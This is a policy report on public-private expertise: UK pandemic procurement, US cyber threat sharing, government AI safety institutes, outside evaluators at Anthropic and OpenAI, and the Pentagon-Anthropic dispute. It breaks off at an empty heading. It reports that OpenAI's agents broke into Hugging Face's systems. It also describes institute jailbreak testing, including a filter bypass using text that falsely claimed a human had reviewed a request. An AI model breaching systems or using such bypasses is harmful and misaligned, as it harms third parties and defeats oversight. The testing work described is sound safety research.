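Ministers also caused some of the confusion. In July 2020, NHS Test and Trace asked the Cabinet Office to approve £1.12 billion for laboratories. Theodore Agnew, the minister responsible, complained that he had less than a day to consider it. The paperwork was late partly because ministers had raised the daily target from 500,000 tests to 800,000, so Jandziol had to rewrite the proposal.

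Skilled buyers also saved the programme hundreds of millions of pounds. The prime minister's office told officials to buy large numbers of rapid tests and finish the deals within a day, but they kept negotiating over a weekend and got the lower price. Testing had a priority mailbox too, and 16 per cent of the offers in it led to contracts, compared with 5.4 to 7.3 per cent in other mailboxes. The agency that later took over testing said all offers had faced the same scientific evaluation. Hallett will assess Test and Trace as a whole in a later report.

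### Recommendations and the government's response

Hallett made 11 recommendations. The most relevant to the use of private expertise are:

- Each of the four governments should have a system ready by July 2027 that can sort offers automatically and connect buying with distribution.
- At least 20 per cent of staff in the central health-buying bodies should train in emergency buying, with a refresher course every year.
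- The governments should agree a list of approved outside specialists before the next pandemic and renew it every three years.
- Experts should draw up designs for ventilators and similar equipment that manufacturers could produce quickly.
- There should be no high priority lane, and officials should judge all offers by the same objective criteria.
- Health departments and treasuries should agree in advance how they will approve emergency spending.

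The training and the list of specialists would work best together, since trained officials would be better-informed buyers. The list could still favour companies that already work for the government, as the New York Fed's experience with BlackRock suggests. Renewing it every three years would give other firms a chance to join.

The government had made some changes before the report came out. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, requires officials to assess conflicts of interest and to publish details of a non-competitive contract both before and after awarding it. In a March 2026 pandemic strategy, the government promised stockpiles that cover social care and a wider range of diseases, though some improvements may not arrive until 2030. In September 2025 the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still below target.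 The government's anti-corruption strategy, published in December 2025, included no measure to prevent another priority lane.

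## Public-private cooperation against cyberattacks in the United States

A government may not know it is under cyberattack until a company tells it. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and used it to spy on the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The government's detection system missed the attack. FireEye, a security company, discovered it in December while investigating a break-in on its own network, and warned the government and the public.

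### Why companies usually see attacks first

Private companies own most American computer networks and run the cloud services that many government agencies use. A security company can spot the same suspicious file at several customers, while an agency mainly sees its own systems. US intelligence agencies have broad powers to monitor networks abroad but much narrower ones at home, so attackers often rent servers inside the country.

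SolarWinds's customers installed the malicious update because it carried the company's genuine digital signature. The federal detection system looked mainly for known threats, so it missed this one. FireEye's staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account and eventually traced the intrusion to the update.

### Information-sharing centres and joint planning

The oldest standing arrangement is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, usually a non-profit body that serves one industry. Members report attacks to the centre, whose analysts warn the other members, generally without naming the victim. Government agencies also send warnings through the centres. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), nine of the 14 federal agencies it examined worked with a centre, and five of them had formal agreements. Some contact was fairly light, such as the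 Coast Guard's meetings with the shipping industry's centre every other month.

The electricity industry's centre goes further by managing a voluntary programme in which companies put sensors on their networks. The Department of Energy supplies intelligence and helps analyse the sensor data. Industries with many small businesses are harder to reach. Department of Agriculture officials told GAO that food and farming companies might have no direct relationship with their department.

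The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative with large technology, telecommunications and security companies since August 2021. Officials and companies write plans together before an attack and compare what they are seeing during one. Companies then act on their own networks, while the government can arrest attackers, disrupt their servers or impose sanctions. Membership is voluntary, and CISA cannot order a company to carry out its part of a plan.

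### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 to investigate major incidents and publish the lessons. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from federal agencies and seven from outside government. The outside members served in a personal capacity, filed financial disclosures and could see classified evidence. The Board had no full-time staff or budget of its own.

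CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could order a review by the Board. Biden ordered the Board to begin with SolarWinds, but the Department of Homeland Security assigned it a newer problem, a flaw in the Log4j software. Its later reviews covered a criminal hacking group and a breach at Microsoft.

The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. But the attackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, too, and a whistleblower said Microsoft had long known about the flaw and refused to fix it. No government body publicly examined this. GAO at first found that the Board had not carried out Biden's order. After the department objected, GAO changed its conclusion, relying partly on a secret White House review it had not seen.

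Some experts and politicians believe a SolarWinds review could have led Microsoft to improve its security before the next breach, but this is hard to prove because the two attacks used different weaknesses. Senator Ron Wyden's suspicion that the department wanted to avoid criticism of the government is also unproven. Still, CISA ran the detection system that had missed the SolarWinds attack, so its director and her superiors should not have had so much control over what the Board investigated.

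### The response to Log4j

Log4j is free software that millions of computers use to keep records of their activity. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, privately reported a serious flaw in Log4j to the volunteers who maintained the software. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. As with Y2K, many organisations did not know which of their systems were affected.

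CISA ordered federal agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems and coordinated with large companies through the Collaborative. It also published a single list of affected products, to which manufacturers and researchers contributed. In July 2022, the Board reported that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, and made 19 recommendations.

This was a good result, but it is unclear how much the cooperation contributed to it. Many companies would have installed the fix anyway, and victims did not have to report attacks. The Board warned that the flaw would persist for years, and in December 2023 the internet company Cloudflare still ranked it among attackers' main targets.

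### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection for sharing cybersecurity information, as the 1998 disclosure law did for Y2K information. Lawyers often call the act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency. The law covers cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack or a weakness, such as an internet address that hackers use or the signature of a malicious file. It also covers defensive measures, which are techniques or tools that detect or stop an attack.

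Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections:

- Companies that follow the Act's rules are not liable for monitoring their own systems or sharing this information.
- Competition law does not prevent companies from exchanging it with one another.
- The public cannot obtain it through freedom of information laws.
- Companies keep their trade secrets and legal privilege in what they share.
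- The Act restricts what federal agencies may do with the information.

The protection covers sharing information but not the underlying security failure, so customers can still sue a company over a breach. The Act does not require anyone to share.

Before sharing threat information, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Agencies have a similar duty. If a criminal sends a malicious email to a hospital, for example, the hospital can pass on the sender's address and the attachment but should remove any patient details. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that agencies had met these privacy requirements, and that the Act had helped information flow between government and companies.

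### Two lapses and a series of short extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 as a government shutdown began. Congress renewed it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date.

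In September, Congress extended the Act for a few more weeks. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, had blocked a longer renewal because he wanted the law to address free speech concerns. Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

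In early December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire on the 11th. The House had voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, and 35 business associations were urging Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill's passage was uncertain because the two parties disagreed over defence spending and Iran, and control of Congress was about to change.

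The first lapse in the protections had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But it lasted just six weeks, and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so it may not show how much the protections matter. A permanent loss might affect companies more, because their lawyers would have to reconsider existing agreements.

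### How much companies use automated sharing

The Act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016. Participants' computers send indicators to the service and receive other participants' indicators in a form that security software can use at once. The department's inspector general reviewed it in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which gives these figures:

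| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items depended mostly on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part, over what The Washington Times (2024) described as unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies.

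The inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep members. An earlier review found that the service did not always give participants the information they needed to deal with a threat, according to Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022). A list of suspicious addresses is of limited use without an explanation of what the attackers were doing or how urgent the danger is.

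Participants interviewed for the 2025 review called the service useful and effective. But only ten of the 135 participants the inspector general asked for their views replied, all of them private organisations, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Some participants are information-sharing centres that can pass the data on to many members, so the cost per organisation reached is lower.

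### The breach of Microsoft's email service

The Board's third review concerned a break-in at Microsoft in May and June 2023. Hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, electronic passes that prove a user has logged in, so anyone with the key could forge them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made business and government systems accept it too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but still had not found the answer when the Board finished its work in March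 2024.

This time a government agency noticed the attack first. State Department staff had written their own rule to flag unusual mailbox access, and they contacted Microsoft on 16 June after the rule triggered alerts. It relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department bought that licence only after the attack, and Microsoft could not supply the earlier logs because it had never collected them. Microsoft's pricing therefore helped determine which victims could investigate for themselves.

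In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft. It told the Board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

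The Board made 25 recommendations. It wanted cloud companies to give customers basic logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also wanted CISA to check the companies' security practices each year and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. Microsoft said it would implement all the recommendations that applied to it, and its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of new features. The company also tied senior executives' pay partly to security targets.

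### Rivals on the panel

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that it was a mistake to put a company's competitors on a board reviewing it. The Board's rules already required members to step aside from reviews of their employers' or competitors' products. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, and two other private-sector members did so. Three officials also withdrew, and colleagues from their agencies replaced them. Eight officials and four outside experts completed the review.

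Silvers said in Pell, Silvers and Patja's podcast interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024), that members had to list their investments and sources of income, which career ethics lawyers examined before each review. Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, but had left to run a policy organisation.

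These rules were stricter than WHO's in 2009 because members with direct conflicts of interest left the review and the report named those who took part. Competitors could still influence the review, since the Board relied partly on their accounts of their own security when it compared them with Microsoft. But the Board's most damaging findings, on the old key and the uncorrected statement, concerned Microsoft's own conduct and did not depend on that comparison.

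### No power to compel evidence

The Board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate. About 100 organisations helped with its first two reviews, and 20 gave evidence on the Microsoft breach. The Board believed Microsoft had answered its questions as well as it could. But when the Board asked in writing about correcting the inaccurate statement, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. A subpoena might not have helped, because courts generally respect that privilege.

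Subpoena power would have mattered more with a less cooperative company. Smith warned that other companies might be less willing than Microsoft to help, and the harsh report could have made them more cautious. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a law to give the Board its own staff, funding and a limited subpoena power that only its federal members could use. By mid-2024 the bill had no sponsor in Congress.

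### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group that had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. According to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, the department said in the dismissal memo that it wanted to stop misusing resources and focus the committees on national security. It invited former members to reapply.

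Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said the new leadership should be free to decide the Board's future because the previous administration had appointed its members. That would justify choosing new members, but it doesn't explain why the old ones could not finish their inquiry first. No replacement board appears to have taken up the inquiry. The Board existed only by executive order and sat inside the department, so its members had no legal protection against being dismissed mid-inquiry.

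CISA has also lost many of its own experts. Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 of the agency's workers had left by September 2026. That month, two senators proposed creating a group of officials and companies to write voluntary security practices for the telecommunications industry. A finished report on Salt Typhoon would have given such a group evidence of what went wrong.

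### Do companies give more than they receive?

Companies have complained for years that they send information to the government and get little back. In 2010 only 27 per cent of 56 industry representatives told GAO that they were getting timely and usable warnings to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). In its 2023 audit, GAO heard of a case in which the FBI briefed an outside organisation on a threat about five months after it came to light. Thirteen of the 21 organisations in that audit, including nine federal agencies, said that limited sharing of classified or sensitive information was a problem.

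Officials have good reasons to keep some information secret. If an agency has gained access to a hacker's server, publishing the server's address may reveal that access and cause the agency to lose its source. Secrecy can also help victims. In July 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The FBI took the keys that unlocked the files and offered them to victims. An early public warning might have ended the FBI's operation.

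Many of the obstacles to sharing cyber threat information have little to do with protecting sources. CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* reports that agencies classify too much and that some lack the technical means to move information from secret networks to ordinary ones. CISA had 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, but a cleared executive can't pass a secret warning to an engineer without clearance. One CISA programme partly avoided this problem by checking companies' network traffic against classified indicators. CISA stopped adding new indicators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and GAO reported that CISA planned to close the programme without a replacement.

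Companies have the strongest case when they complain about delay and unnecessary secrecy. An engineer usually needs to know which address to block, not how the government found it. CISA has begun monthly classified briefings for operators of critical infrastructure, but as of September 2025 it had not shown GAO how well they worked compared with its other methods.

Companies hold back information as well. In 2023 Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA until it was more certain of what had happened, and CISA eventually approached the company. Justice Department officials said that some firms still worried about competition law, despite the exemption, and that others feared cooperation would hurt their business or bring trouble with regulators. A company that admits a breach may also lose customers, and limits on liability do not prevent that.

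In 2022, Congress decided to make some cyberattack reports mandatory. Under a rule that will probably take effect in early 2027, most larger companies in 16 critical sectors will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). CISA should then hear about more attacks, but it will have fewer experienced staff to analyse the reports and warn other companies.

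## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a body to test the most capable AI models, so that officials would have some expertise of their own before a crisis. Nobody outside a company can examine its new model before release without the company's permission, so both bodies rely on pre-release access, which developers have given voluntarily.

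### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

The British government started its Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. Ministers modelled the taskforce on Kate Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce and, according to BusinessCloud, wanted its chair to have the same delegated authority to make decisions quickly. Its job was less clearly defined than that of Bingham's team, which had a product to buy. The AI team first had to work out which dangers were real and how to measure them. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

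Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was a technology entrepreneur who had invested in AI. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Officials also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. These terms were stricter than those for Moncef Slaoui, who kept his GSK shares while helping the American government choose vaccines. But Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, so he still had a professional interest in technology companies, as Bingham had in biotechnology.

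An advisory body drawn from universities, industry and government helped plan the research. Its vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and was helping to organise the prime minister's AI summit, according to the taskforce's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

In 11 weeks the taskforce hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several nonprofits. Computer Weekly quoted its claim that they had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them and had increased the government's capacity about tenfold. Hogarth's second progress report, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the team's combined experience at 150 years.

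The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it has survived a change of government and the loss of its emergency status. In July 2026 ministers decided to move it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. They also announced another AI taskforce, this one to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. Computer Weekly reported that they again named the Vaccine Taskforce as the model.

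### Recruitment and pay

The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. Its director and chief research officer lead it jointly. It also funds work elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 the programme had £27 million from the institute and its partners and was supporting 60 projects.

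Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many people from AI companies. An undated advert for a job at the British institute, on the job site Jobijoba, offered up to £145,000 for the most senior technical grade: a £68,770 salary plus a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The allowance more than doubles the salary without changing the pay scale for everyone else. The job also required security clearance, for which applicants need at least two years' residence in Britain, so the institute could not easily hire someone living in San Francisco.

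The hiring process was another obstacle. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that the people it wanted were used to the way technology companies hire. The Commission approved exceptions to the usual rules. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the Commission publishes all such exceptions for senior posts. The institute's chief technology adviser, Jade Leung, credited the process with letting the institute compete for specialists in demand worldwide. Having a regulator approve exceptions in advance seems a better way to hire quickly than appointing someone without open competition and having to defend the choice afterwards, as Britain did with Bingham.

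People also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the taskforce, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The official advice on the appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information and that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters. It also acknowledged that it would be hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA. A House of Commons committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Neither case shows that Anthropic influenced the institute's tests. But officials who test a company's models may later want to work for it, and the institute can hardly avoid this because it recruits from such a small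 field.

### Testing without a legal right

BusinessCloud reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the taskforce "deep access" to their models in 2023. The institute says it has priority access to leading models, but it is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or stop a company from releasing one.

Under an approach it set out in 2024, the institute also publishes only a selection of its results and restricts commercially sensitive and national security information. It keeps details of its methods secret so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests. The institute has good reasons for these limits, but because of them readers cannot tell from the published results what it has left out.

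The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, describes how its staff try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. They look in particular for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works on many harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested, but developers had made the task harder. For two models released six months apart, experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. Because the institute tests several companies' models, it can make comparisons that no single developer could easily make.

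Companies benefit from this work too. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credited the British institute and its American counterpart with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and the ways attackers think. Government testers found, for example, that text falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get past Anthropic's filters, and the company fixed the flaw.

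### The American centre and its changes of purpose

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with it in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised in a department statement that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre became the industry's main contact in government, with a narrower focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

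In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release and to keep assessing them afterwards, according to CIO Dive. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the older agreements had been renegotiated to match the new administration's priorities. Because the agreements are voluntary, a new government can change the terms as easily as a company can.

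The centre has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties, which include testing American companies' models and defending those companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An office with both jobs may find it awkward to publish bad news about an American model, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

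The centre has more freedom when assessing some foreign models. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It needed no agreement with the developers, so it could choose its own tests and publish without negotiating redactions.

Money is a more basic limit. The centre had $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre would benefit from more. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year. With about a tenth of that, the centre has to rely on developers for much of what it knows about their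 models.

### The nuclear agency's help for Anthropic

The US government knows more about nuclear weapons than AI companies do. An AI developer wants its models to help a student with reactor physics and refuse someone trying to build a bomb, but much of the knowledge needed to tell them apart is secret. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency first tested whether Claude models could give dangerous help. The two then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, and announced it in August 2025.

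The agency could not share weapons secrets with Anthropic, which did not want to share its users' conversations. So the agency wrote a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to generate hundreds of artificial test questions. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons-related questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, however, it flagged some harmless discussions of nuclear news.

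This way of sharing expertise required few resources, because other developers could use the same approach. Anthropic had no independent way to check whether the list covered the right dangers, so it had to trust the agency, whereas officials usually have to trust a company about its own model.

### Independent evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included outside assessment.

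In negotiations as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic said the claim did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions.

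On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what it understood about its systems and what evaluators did. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

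- At the first, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at this level.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public without revealing the missing text.
- At the third, which so far only METR has, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights.

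METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they have given it free use of their models. Its donors include the British institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic does pay its commercial evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture and Anthropic have also agreed to spend at least $1 billion each on developing new safeguards, so Accenture risks losing more than an evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic.

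METR had already spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for a separate project. In November it reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

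Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions weeks before selling shares to the public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company could use it to hide almost anything important about how it builds its models.

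### Independent evaluators at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. They had six days on site in total and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they considered less reliable than people's.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the terms the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

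| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Only that run; a wider study of monitoring was still under negotiation |
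| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter, and Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

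Critics thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, believed that it was quietly abandoning the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that evaluators could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say on much of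 what they could investigate. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

### Who controls the terms

Voluntary access has let outsiders see more than a hurried law might have. METR, for example, interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw scores for unreleased models. A law would probably list documents that companies had to hand over, and a reluctant company could supply only those. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because the public has little cause to believe a developer's own account of its safety.

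But the evaluators can't make a company keep its promises. OpenAI reduced its offer between September and November, and the evaluators could only accept the new terms or decline. Companies also choose who examines them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR's reports on Anthropic were not especially tactful, though they might have been harder to write if METR had depended on Anthropic's fees.

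Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because their powers come from law. Bank examiners also keep much of what they learn confidential, but the bank does not decide what their superiors may read.

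Voluntary testing therefore seems to work best on faults the company wants to fix, such as a gap in its filters. It is less reliable when an honest answer might delay a release or help a competitor. A government institute could read the unredacted reports in confidence, since its staff already handle secret information. It would need enough experts to judge them, which is more realistic for Britain's institute, with 200 staff, than for an American centre with $10 million a year.

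## US government dealings with AI companies over hacking risks in 2026

In 2026 American officials had to decide how to respond to AI models that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Voluntary agreements let them test such models before release but gave them no authority over the release itself. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, was the first company to announce such a model.

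### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, for tasks such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. The Pentagon wanted a new contract allowing it to use the models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the two sides negotiated for months before Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models.

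*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received this designation before. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Amodei replied the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), arguing that contractors could still use Claude for other work and that the law required Hegseth to choose the least restrictive way of protecting the supply chain. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon replaced them.

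Hegseth made the decision, but Anthropic knew far more than he did about how it had trained Claude. The Pentagon feared that the company might design the model to refuse a task the department considered necessary and within the contract. A buyer with that fear could choose another supplier, but the designation also restricted what other companies could buy.

Anthropic challenged both designations, which the government had made under separate laws. In August a California judge ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's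 view that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to many software suppliers, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies might now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. The majority also relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which may make other developers less open about theirs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that Anthropic was challenging the ruling.

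### Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos

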